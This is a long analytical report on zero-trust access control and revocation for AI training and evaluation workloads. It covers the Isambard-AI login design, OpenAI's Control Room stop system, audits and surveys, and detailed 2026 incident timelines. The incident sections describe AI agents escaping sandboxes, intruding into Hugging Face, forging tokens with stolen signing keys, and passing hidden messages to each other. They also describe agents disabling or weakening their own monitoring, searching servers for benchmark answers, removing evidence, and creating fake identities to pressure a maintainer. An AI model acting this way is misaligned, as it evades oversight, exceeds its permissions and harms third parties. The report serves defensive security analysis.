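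Anyone can open a Hugging Face account and upload files, so the attackers did not need a stolen token. A signature check would have helped only if the user's software had required OpenAI's signature and refused to run anything else in the repository. A lab could enforce this by letting its machines download only from an internal repository where someone has already checked each model's publisher and files.

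Removing the repository did not protect people who had already run the loader. HiddenLayer advises them to wipe the computer and replace every credential stored on it, including login cookies, which can let an attacker bypass a second login step. If one of those credentials gave write access to the lab's own model repository, the attacker could replace a model there. An inference service that checked signatures would detect the change, unless the signing key had been on the same computer.

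## Deployment reports, audits and surveys

Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer at the University of Bristol, is one of the better-documented AI clusters with a zero-trust design. The fine-tuning job would use three-quarters of its 5,448 GPUs. In *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*, Alam, Woods and colleagues (2024) describe how they control access to the cluster. They wrote the paper when only the first phase, with 168 GPUs, was in service.

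Supercomputer centres usually trust everyone inside the network, which lets programs use the hardware at full speed. The Bristol team wanted to keep that speed, give university researchers an easy login and meet the security requirements of government users such as the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They put most of the checks at the entrance. Login services run in a public cloud, away from the supercomputer, and security monitoring runs in a second cloud account. No single administrator has access to everything.

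### From a university login to a running job

A researcher reaches Isambard-AI like this:

1. A project leader with an allocation of computing time invites the researcher to join. The project has an end date and a resource limit.
2. The researcher runs a small program on their laptop, which sends their public key and opens a login page.
3. An identity broker passes them to their own university to log in, through a European service called MyAccessID.
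4. The project portal confirms that they still belong to a project and looks up their Linux accounts. They have a separate account for each project.
5. A certificate authority signs the key, which produces a certificate that works for a limited time.
6. The researcher connects through a locked-down relay machine to a login node, where they can submit jobs to the Slurm scheduler.

The third step handles departures well, because a researcher who leaves their university can't log in again even if nobody tells Bristol. Project leaders can also remove people at any time. The design allows for a kill switch that someone outside the Isambard team can operate, either to cut one user's connection or, in an emergency, to shut the relay to everyone.

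Companies and government bodies, including the AI Safety Institute, do not belong to MyAccessID. Their staff use separate accounts that the Isambard team manages, so presumably somebody has to tell the team when a staff member changes jobs. The automatic check therefore misses some of the users with the strictest security requirements.

Alam and colleagues describe the certificates as short-lived but give no lifetime. The lifetime hardly matters for a long training job, because the certificate controls the login, not the job. Alam and colleagues also don't describe what happens to a running job when the researcher who started it loses access. On an ordinary Slurm cluster, the job keeps running, because Slurm starts it under the researcher's Linux account and it doesn't need the researcher to stay connected.

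If the engineer in the running example left on day 12, the consequences on such a cluster would be:

| What the engineer had | What ends it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to log in again | The university or the project portal refuses | At the next attempt after the records change |
| An open connection | Somebody uses the kill switch, or the engineer disconnects | Depends on who notices |
| The fine-tuning job | Somebody cancels it in Slurm | Day 21, if nobody does |

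The job could consume another 884,736 GPU-hours, and cutting the certificate's lifetime from twelve hours to one would not reduce that. Bristol may well cancel such jobs by hand. It would be more reliable for the portal to notify Slurm whenever it removes a user, so that Slurm can prompt the project leader to take over the job or let it end at the next checkpoint. Slurm could also reject any job whose time limit runs past the end of its project.

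The team finished the work in under six months, helped by having few older systems to maintain. At a workshop in September 2024, 45 trainees logged in and ran notebooks at the same time. Most liked the experience, apart from some who knew only traditional clusters. Alam and colleagues report that the zones can be confusing and will be harder to manage as the service grows. They also note that encryption is still uncommon in the fast networks and shared file systems that supercomputers use, so the inside of the cluster remains largely a trusted zone.

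The workshop is decent evidence that the login system is usable, but it didn't test revocation or resistance to attack. An independent assessment against the UK's Cyber Assessment Framework was still to come.

### OpenAI's 35-second stop

OpenAI has built the missing link between a withdrawn permission and a running job, at least for jobs that generate text. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The company included the system in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps:

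1. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model in a research job. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's ID to Control Room.
2. Control Room marks the job as terminated.
3. The next time the job asks a model to generate something, the inference engine checks whether the job may still run.
4. The engine refuses the request.

This is a fairly pure form of continuous authorisation. The 35-second delay comes from caching earlier permission checks, the same compromise that a dataset store makes when it caches answers about tokens. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room fails or is tampered with, the engine refuses all the requests it covers until the service returns. Control Room already covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to others.

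*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, adds that the stop happens in the inference infrastructure, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function.

The figure doesn't apply to every AI workload. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, so it has to keep generating text, and the engine can soon stall the job by refusing its requests. The fine-tuning job in the running example learns from a fixed dataset. It may never send an inference request for the engine to refuse, in which case the lab has to stop the processes through the scheduler. A script that an agent launched before the halt could also keep running unless something else stops it.

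### What the 35 seconds leaves out

The time taken to stop a job is counted from the decision to stop it, whether a person or a system makes that decision. An incident on 20 September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, shows how much time can pass before or after that decision. An agent in a training environment found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

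Here is the same timeline with a 35-second stop, assuming that the workload occupied 4,096 GPUs:

| Case | Exposure window | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | About 2 h 42 min | 11,059 |
| Stop order as soon as staff acknowledge the alert | 15 min 35 s | 1,064 |
| Automatic stop order at the alert | 12 min 35 s | 859 |
| Stop order 2.5 hours after the alert | About 2 h 43 min | 11,099 |

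Control Room would have helped a great deal if staff were ready to stop the run but had no working way to do it, and would have saved almost nothing if they spent most of the time deciding. Stan's account doesn't divide the two and a half hours between deciding and trying to stop the run, so we can't use the incident to estimate how much a faster stop would help. Once the stop takes 35 seconds, though, detection accounts for most of the total even in the table's best case, and eliminating those 35 seconds would save only about 40 GPU-hours.

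Detection also depends on a monitor that the workload can't change. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases of agents weakening their own monitoring. Control Room's fail-closed design might not catch this, because a monitor that stops reporting may never send a job's ID, and the job would then keep passing the permission check.

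A lab can run the monitor under a separate identity and deny the job permission to edit the monitor's settings. It can also send a harmless test event through the monitor every minute, from a machine the job can't reach, and pause the job if the expected alert doesn't arrive. Some signals, such as the job's activity log, will still come from inside the job. An access rule can reasonably use these signals to restrict the job, because an agent has little reason to fake evidence against itself, although an outside attacker might. The rule should not use them to restore permissions or cancel an alert from another source.

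### Audits of plans and programmes

Government audits are more independent than a company's account of its own system, but most do not examine anything close to a running job. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its broadest review of zero trust, *Cybersecurity*, on 18 November 2026. It compares the implementation plans of 22 civilian agencies with selected guidance from NIST and the White House budget office. As of August 2026, five of the 22 agencies had addressed all of that guidance.

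*Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (FedScoop, 2026) reports on an audit of agencies' zero-trust plans, although its headline suggests a count of working systems. Twenty agencies had fully developed plans, NASA's plan met the requirements in part, and the Department of Health and Human Services had no central plan because it tracks progress across its component agencies instead. GAO also checked whether agencies had documented the zero-trust maturity of their most important systems. Thirteen had done so fully, six partly and three not at all.

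The 40 recommendations in GAO's *Information Security* give a better idea of the criteria. One is that the Department of Agriculture fully identify the actors in its IT environment, and another is that the Department of Commerce document who is responsible for its zero-trust work. The first is directly useful for AI, since an agency can't revoke the access of a training job it doesn't know about. But an agency could satisfy both and still let a job keep its permissions for three weeks without a check.

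In a review of eight cloud systems, GAO found that agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for three. It also found that some agencies had a monitoring plan but didn't always review what the cloud provider sent them. In another review, of 24 major Defense Department IT business programmes, GAO found that four had no plan to adopt zero trust by the department's 2027 deadline.

FedTech's *Zero-Trust Implementation* (2026) lists 152 activities in the Defense Department's zero trust plan, 91 at the "target" level and 61 at the "advanced" level. By the end of 2024 the department reported that it had completed 14% of its target activities, according to KPMG (2025), a consultancy with a commercial interest in helping to complete the others. That would be about 13 of the 91 if every activity counts equally.

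| Review | Sample | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, civilian agencies | 22 agencies | Whether plans addressed selected guidance | 5 fully, 17 not fully |
| GAO, cloud security | 8 systems | Whether agencies fully performed continuous monitoring | 3 of 8 |
| GAO, defence IT | 24 programmes | Whether a zero-trust plan existed | 4 had none |
| Defense Department, reported by KPMG | Whole department | Share of target activities complete | 14% |

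None of these results measures how often breaches occur or how long revocation takes. The cloud audit comes closest to measuring ongoing operation, because agencies have to keep monitoring their systems, but it covered only eight systems, too few to represent the government.

Adversarial tests, in which specialists attack a system with permission, are much more informative. The US Navy put Flank Speed, its cloud service for email and documents, through simulated attacks, and reported in 2024 that the service had met 151 of the 152 activities. That score is still only a count of activities. A test of an AI cluster would be more useful if it reported how far the testers got with a stolen job token, when the defenders noticed, and how long after that the token stayed valid and the job kept running. Flank Speed also serves people at laptops, so it isn't much of a guide to a cluster where 4,096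 GPUs share data over links that no gateway inspects.

### Official guidance on AI and agent identity

The newest detailed US guidance on implementing zero trust treats software as something to identify and control, but most of it is not specific to AI. The *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer*, which the National Security Agency (NSA) published in January 2026, divides the 91 target activities into a discovery phase (14 activities), a first phase (36) and a second phase (41). In the discovery phase, an organisation gathers information about its data, applications, users and "non-person entities", a category that would include training jobs and AI agents.

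The NSA may write guidelines for the advanced level later. In ITPro's *What security teams need to know*, Brian Soby, the technology chief of AppOmni, praised the current guidelines for going beyond "authenticate, then trust". His praise seems fair, although AppOmni sells security software. An organisation following the guidelines could still spend a long time on the inventory before it re-checks anything.

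In July 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published "The Journey to Zero Trust", which Bordoloi (2026) describes as a guide to help civilian agencies move away from defences at the network edge. It too is not specific to AI. The NSA, CISA and partner agencies in other countries had issued guidance for AI in April 2024. That guidance, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, recommends a zero-trust approach and strict access controls on model weights.

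NIST's security controls for AI are still in draft. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The paper outlines a proposed project for comment and is not binding. Until NIST finishes this work, a lab has to decide for itself how to apply the general guidance. For example, it might set a maximum time between a revocation order and the end of a job's last process.

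### What survey respondents report

Surveys cover many more organisations than audits, but they rely on what people believe about their own systems. Market Connections and GovExec surveyed 275 IT and security leaders in US civilian and defence agencies. According to Route Fifty's *From Policy to Practice*, nearly all agreed that zero trust should govern AI like any other identity, but only 11% had fully integrated AI into their zero-trust architecture. Only 24% had real visibility into AI systems' use of APIs (the interfaces through which programs call each other), and 13% enforced security policy consistently across AI agents, applications, devices and cloud services.

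With 275 respondents, the margin of error on the 11% and 13% figures would be about four percentage points if the sample were random. The wording is a bigger problem, because Route Fifty's summary doesn't give the questions or name a sponsor. "Fully integrated" could mean that every AI agent has a revocable identity or only that the agency's policy has a section on AI, so the 11% figure doesn't measure how many agencies can stop an AI agent. The gap between intention and practice is probably real, because respondents have little reason to make themselves look worse.

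In a 2024 survey of 818 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, about 20% reported a formal process for offboarding and revoking API keys, the long-lived passwords that programs often use. The Alliance ran the survey for Astrix, which sells software for managing non-human identities and so benefits from a low number. The figure also doesn't measure how quickly organisations revoke keys.

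Confidence is an even weaker measure. Security Magazine reports that in an earlier survey of US federal agencies, 63% of respondents expected to meet the government's zero-trust requirements on time or early, and 92% were confident in their agency's ability to defend against cyber threats. GAO's review of the 22 agencies' plans suggests that some of these answers were too optimistic, though the review and the survey used different criteria.

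A better survey would ask about one recent event, for example, "The last time you revoked a running workload's access, how many minutes passed before every service refused it, and how did you measure this?" Many people would answer that they don't know, which would also be a useful result.

### Adoption rates and breach counts

An adoption rate doesn't measure how thoroughly labs apply zero trust. A lab can count as an adopter even if it checks a training job only at launch, or if its identity system can revoke tokens at a few services but not at the dataset store. Company announcements, such as Google's Beyond Zero paper and Anthropic's list of protections for model weights, describe controls without showing how often they fail.

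Comparing breaches before and after adoption seems more direct, but timing can create an improvement out of nothing. Organisations often buy security systems after a bad year. If a lab averages two incidents a year and adopts zero trust after a year with four, there is about an 86% chance that the next year will have fewer than four, even if the new system does nothing. (This assumes that incidents are independent of each other.)

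Better monitoring can produce the opposite error. Suppose zero trust really does reduce a lab's incidents from ten to seven a year, and the new logs also double the share that staff notice:

```
before:  10 incidents × 40% noticed = 4.0 on record
after:    7 incidents × 80% noticed = 5.6 on record
```

A lab can become safer even as its recorded incidents rise by 40%. Organisations also tend to change several things at once, so comparing incident counts before and after continuous authorisation can't isolate its effect. A lab that introduces it may hire more security staff and delete old accounts in the same year, and attackers may change their methods or choose other targets.

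Comparing adopters with other organisations avoids some of these problems, but adopters often have larger security budgets and more attractive things to steal. Serious breaches are also rare, so a study needs a large sample. If 10% of organisations without zero trust and 5% of those with it had a serious breach each year, a study would need about 430 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. GAO's audit covered 22 agencies, which would be too few even if the auditors had counted breaches.

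A lab can measure revocation much more easily on its own systems. It can pick harmless jobs at random, order their access withdrawn, and record when each service refuses them and when the last process ends. If 100 drills all finish within five minutes, the lab can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of similar revocations would take longer. A lab with many clusters could also roll out a new control to them in random order and compare drill times between clusters that have the control and clusters that don't yet have it.

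These drills begin with a stop order, so they leave out detecting the problem and deciding to act, which may have taken most of the time in OpenAI's September incident. To include those steps, the lab needs a test team to misuse a job's credentials without warning the people on duty.

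## Incident reports: what access controls did when AI workloads went wrong

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The agents were working on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and some of them searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers. No outsider had hijacked them. Both companies published detailed accounts, which makes this one of the best-documented cases of an AI workload exceeding its permissions.

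According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents could download software packages through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI hosted. Many research workloads shared one credential for it. Because Artifactory could fetch files from outside, an agent that misused it could reach the internet indirectly.

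### Signal, decision and cut-off

On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in the package service and gained administrator rights. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service and caused an outage. While repairing the service on 5 July, responders found an administrator account that nobody had authorised. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, then brought up a rebuilt version early on 6 July and stopped giving new workloads the shared credential.

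The agents were back on the internet less than two days later. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that they also found a part of the rebuilt service that required no credential and used it to leave each other messages. Revoking credentials can't close a route like this. On 9 July the service issued anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year, although the agents' later attempts to gain administrator rights at that stage failed.

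Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) covers what happened next. In a summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company counts about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The early actions were mostly on other companies' machines. The agents first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face data-processing worker on Saturday 11 July, and ran their own commands on one of these workers about eleven and a half hours later. Hugging Face's security team cut off the agents' network access on 13 July.

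At that point Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it, and OpenAI didn't know its agents were involved. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July without naming a culprit. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual use of identities connected with the package service. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials its responders had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. The companies then realised they were investigating the same incident.

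The delays below follow from the times in OpenAI's report, all in UTC, and from the last action that Hugging Face recovered:

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain administrator rights at the package service, 26 June 20:15 | Responders open a security incident, 5 July 19:50 | 8 days 23 h 35 min |
| Rebuilt package service comes online, 6 July 01:16 | Agents reach the internet again, 8 July 00:06 | 1 day 22 h 50 min |
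| Agents reach the internet again, 8 July 00:06 | Identity-related alert at OpenAI, 19 July 12:03 | 11 days 11 h 57 min |
| First secrets leave a Hugging Face worker, 11 July 04:38 | Last recovered action, 13 July 14:14 | 2 days 9 h 36 min |
| Identity-related alert, 19 July 12:03 | Responders begin stopping the runs, 19 July 17:37 | 5 h 34 min |
| Identity-related alert, 19 July | OpenAI reports the model family shut down, by 23 July | About 4 days |
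| OpenAI reports the model family shut down, by 23 July | OpenAI shuts down one more checkpoint, 29 July | About 6 days |

Most of the exposure window at OpenAI passed before detection, but the agents also did harm in the five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. Two hours and 40 minutes into that period, they read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An hour and a quarter later they controlled one of the underlying machines, and at 16:48 an agent created an administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later. An agent solved its assigned challenge at 17:34, three minutes before anyone began stopping the runs.

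OpenAI doesn't say how much of that time staff spent investigating and how much they spent deciding. The alert concerned the package service's identities, and staff linked it to ExploitGym only later. A faster way to stop runs would therefore have helped only once staff knew which runs to stop. Giving each evaluation run its own identity, and recording that identity with every request the run made through the package service, could have helped them find those runs much sooner.

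The handling of the early alert on 27 June was a different kind of failure. The monitoring worked and the responders found the right evaluation within a reasonable time, but they let the evaluation continue. Their decision is understandable, since network scanning is fairly normal during a hacking test. OpenAI now acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

### Finding every copy of the model

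The main model behind the intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. By 23 July the company had reported that all workloads using that family of models were shut down, and had locked down the weights. It also says that all training and inference for the model and its derivatives ended on 25 July, but does not explain how the two dates fit together. On 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint from the family that had little traffic.

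A missed checkpoint is easy to imagine in any large lab. Researchers copy checkpoints, fine-tune them and give them new names, so a list that somebody compiles during an emergency will probably be incomplete. Park and Sandhu's idea of a derivative object would help here. If the repository had recorded the parent of every checkpoint, one rule could have denied access to the whole family:

```
DENY  any workload to LOAD checkpoint c
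IF    c, or any ancestor of c, is suspended
```

Such a rule would have to apply to running copies as well as new downloads. OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began replacing their encryption keys. These steps limit later access but do not affect copies that are already running.

### One credential that reached little, and one that reached too much

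The agents made very uneven progress inside Hugging Face because its credentials had very different permissions. One agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, took temporary credentials from a data-processing worker. These credentials let it read information about that machine and the workload on it, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to list resources across the wider cluster or read the cluster's stored secrets. Least privilege limited the damage even though the credentials were genuine and unexpired.

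Other agents got much further. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an Italian technology company's summary of the Hugging Face report, describes a shared connector that somebody had mistakenly given full administrator rights. One stolen credential for the connector gave access to several internal clusters. OpenAI says agents went from running code on a single worker to having administrative access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours.

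The noze account puts the administrator step at 22:43 UTC on 11 July, while OpenAI's puts it around midnight and describes the access at that point as equivalent to an administrator's but read-only. By early 12 July, agents had shown they could also create workloads in connected clusters.

The refusal stopped one agent from taking one route, but it doesn't show that the worker's credentials were safe. According to noze, an agent elsewhere in the campaign used a machine's credentials to request new tokens for other identities. An operator who tested only the refused route could have missed this risk. A useful permission test also has to check which further credentials a workload can obtain with the ones it already has.

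Hugging Face had protected its source code partly by network location, a weakness that zero trust is supposed to remove. Agents found a key for the company's virtual private network (VPN) among its stored secrets and used it to connect an outside machine. noze reports that 181 devices were then within reach. After getting past the network protection, the agents downloaded four private code repositories. Tailscale, which makes the VPN and has an interest in describing it as fixable, says that workload identity federation, network logs and safer defaults could have reduced the risk. Under workload identity federation, software proves its identity to get temporary access, so nobody has to store a reusable key that could leak.

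### After the theft of a signing key

The agents stole signing keys from both companies. At Hugging Face, a compromised workload could read cluster secrets, including a signing key. The agents used this key to forge tokens that Hugging Face's storage system accepted, and with one of them downloaded a private 731-megabyte file related to a security benchmark.

On 13 July they also took the key that OpenAI's package service used to sign tokens, and used it to forge an administrator token. Six days later, agents running a different model in a separate evaluation found the stolen key material in a part of the service that anyone could read. They used it to forge another administrator token, which the service accepted. Presumably nobody had replaced the key because nobody yet knew about the theft.

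Revoking tokens one at a time fails in this situation. Suppose a thief has the key that signs tokens for the fine-tuning job:

1. The thief writes a token that names the job, grants access to the model repository and expires in five minutes.
2. The repository finds a correct signature and accepts the token.
3. The lab becomes suspicious and revokes the job's real token. The forged one still works.
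4. The lab finds the forged token and blocks it too, and the thief signs another.
5. The thief's access ends when the repository stops trusting the old key.

Shorter token lifetimes don't help because the thief chooses the expiry date and can make a new token every five minutes. Asking the issuer about each token works better, provided the issuer checks it against a record of the tokens it has issued. A forged token wouldn't be in that record, but it would be approved if the issuer only verified the signature.

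Replacing the key invalidates every legitimate token it signed, so all 4,096 workers need new ones at once, but an issuer can probably supply them within a minute. Finding every service that still trusts the old public key takes longer, and the lab also has to fix the flaw that let the thief get the private key. Keeping the private key inside a hardware device would limit the theft. An attacker who controlled the issuer could still request signatures from the device, but couldn't copy the key and use it six days later.

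In an earlier case, in 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China used a single stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a validation error let it sign tokens for organisations too. The US Cyber Safety Review Board found in 2024 that Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after the process contributed to an outage. It had no automatic process, so the old key kept working. The State Department found the intrusion in its own mail logs before Microsoft noticed it.

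### Which controls might have stopped it?

No one has rerun the July incident with different settings, so the judgements below are inferences from the published timelines.

| What the agents did | Shorter tokens | Narrower permissions | Automatic cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the internet through the package service | No; part of the service needed no credential | Yes, if the service could not fetch arbitrary outside addresses | Perhaps, if monitoring had recognised the traffic |
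| Used 14 Hugging Face user tokens that they found in a public dataset | Probably, if the tokens had expired by then | Partly; the tokens allowed writing as well as reading | Yes, if a scanner had found and revoked them first |
| Went from one worker to several clusters | Unlikely to help much | Yes, at the shared connector | Yes, if somebody had combined the alerts |
| Joined the private network with a stored key | Probably | Yes, if the key had admitted only approved machines | Perhaps |
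| Forged tokens with stolen signing keys | No | Yes, if workloads could not read the keys | Only by replacing the keys |
| Read 956 secrets after the alert on 19 July | Unlikely to help much | Probably | Yes, if the system knew which runs to stop |

Narrower permissions would have helped most, and they wouldn't have required any detection. The shared connector is the clearest example. If it had held only the rights it needed, it would have given access to far less, however quickly the agents worked.

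Short-lived tokens seem to offer much less protection here than in the usual case of a stolen credential, because an attacker who controls a running workload can often collect its next token as soon as the old one expires. OpenAI's agents had internet access for about 276 hours before the alert on 19 July, so cutting a token's lifetime from one hour to five minutes would have shortened that exposure by at most 0.3%. The user tokens and the VPN key are the exceptions, because the agents found them in storage and could not renew them.

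Automatic cut-off is harder to judge. Several monitoring systems at Hugging Face produced signals during the attack, but noze reports that nobody raised their priority, so nobody viewed them together. A rule that acted on each weak signal separately would probably have interrupted a lot of harmless work, which is a problem with any detector of rare events. The case for an immediate stop was stronger on 19 July. If the system that OpenAI announced in November had halted the right runs within 35 seconds of the alert, it would have acted more than two and a half hours before the agents read the 956 secrets, though still six days after they had finished with Hugging Face.

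Re-checking an ExploitGym run every minute would not have been enough by itself, because the evaluation, the model and the project were all genuine. Re-checking misses a stolen token for the same reason. The rule would also have needed an attribute that reflects what the run is doing, such as whether it has contacted anything outside its approved list, directly or through another service. OpenAI's records from the package service might have supplied that attribute, but only if someone had connected them to the rule in advance.

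### What the companies changed

Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing other secrets as a precaution. It tightened its admission controls, which decide what workloads a cluster will accept. The attack had spread through its clusters over a weekend, and the company set up alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. According to noze, workloads in the cluster can no longer reach the cloud service that hands out machine credentials, which closes one of the routes the agents used.

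During the investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. It now advises other organisations to have such a model ready, which is good advice for anyone who needs to understand a log quickly to decide whether to revoke access.

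OpenAI's first steps on 20 July give an idea of the scale. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories in the package service that they had used for messages. They blocked ExploitGym and later removed the package service from that research environment altogether. The plan of action that followed includes these access measures:

- Research clusters may connect only to a tightly controlled set of outside destinations.
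- High-risk workloads may not reach the internet, either directly or through another service. Some may use a store of saved web pages.
- Separate firewalls enforce these limits, and a workload cannot change its own network boundary.
- Untrusted model code runs inside a virtual machine, with one layer of network control at the sandbox and another at the cluster.
- Responders will be able to halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task.

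The second measure deals most directly with what went wrong, since the agents had no direct internet connection in July either. The plan covers credentials in much less detail. OpenAI had already stopped giving new workloads the shared package credential on 5 and 6 July, but the plan sets no maximum token lifetime and doesn't commit OpenAI to giving each run a separate identity. Without those, responders may again have trouble tracing an alert to a job.

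OpenAI now uses AI monitors to read its models' reasoning and actions in a growing share of research work, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, an evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The company is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

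If the new rule had applied to the alert on 19 July, it would have required a pause by about 12:33, five hours before the actual pause and before the agents read the secrets. The comparison is generous, because the rule covers alerts from the new monitors and the July alert came from a different tool. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That may well be right, but the company made the estimate after studying exactly what the agents did. In the September incident described earlier, staff still took about two and a half hours after an alert to end a run.

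### When the permission itself is too broad

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a related incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against misuse and given the agents open internet access, so they didn't have to break out of anything. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

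In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agent.

Ten of 122 is about 8%, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how often such agents misbehave. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules.

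At AISI, detection again took longer than the response. The unsanctioned behaviour started on 25 July, and around three days later, on the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. OpenAI, which had a larger and more complicated environment, took five and a half hours to begin stopping its runs on 19 July.

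Re-checking permissions more often would have made no difference, because open internet access was what AISI had approved. A narrower rule might have:

```
PERMIT run to CONNECT to site s
IF    s is among run.approved_sites
AND   the request only downloads
OTHERWISE DENY
```

This would let an agent fetch the tools it needed but block attempts to open an account or submit code. OpenAI's experience shows that this isn't enough, because an approved service can forward requests elsewhere. The agents in that incident also sent instructions and stolen data through well-known public websites, which a filter based on site reputation would have allowed.

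AISI says the permission was broad because it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Shajari's model addresses this problem, in which evidence remains authentic but no longer applies. A lab could make internet approval expire whenever it tests a more capable model, so that somebody has to reconsider it. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is adding detailed network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a run.

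### What incident reports cannot show

Incident reports seldom cover attacks that access controls stopped. OpenAI mentions a few blocked attempts, such as one to read the cluster's secrets with worker credentials, because they were part of a larger incident. If every credential at Hugging Face had been that limited, there might have been no report. So nobody can work out from these cases what share of attacks continuous authorisation stops.

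These accounts also come from companies with a stake in the result. OpenAI ran the agents it describes, although the security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate key findings, and OpenAI arranged for two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review the models' behaviour. Hugging Face was the victim. noze points out that Hugging Face's timeline isn't independent forensic confirmation, even if its detail makes it easier to check.

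Even an honest investigator can miss much of what agents did. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after working out the encoding. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation from September 2026, used public traces of the attack and found behaviour that neither company had described. It reports that the agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face and tried to remove evidence of their work. A list of what agents accessed, or of which credentials to revoke, is therefore a minimum.

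Companies could fill part of the gap by also publishing data on denied requests. For the weeks around an incident, a lab could state how many requests its policy engine denied, how many of those came from the workloads involved, and which denials led a person to investigate.
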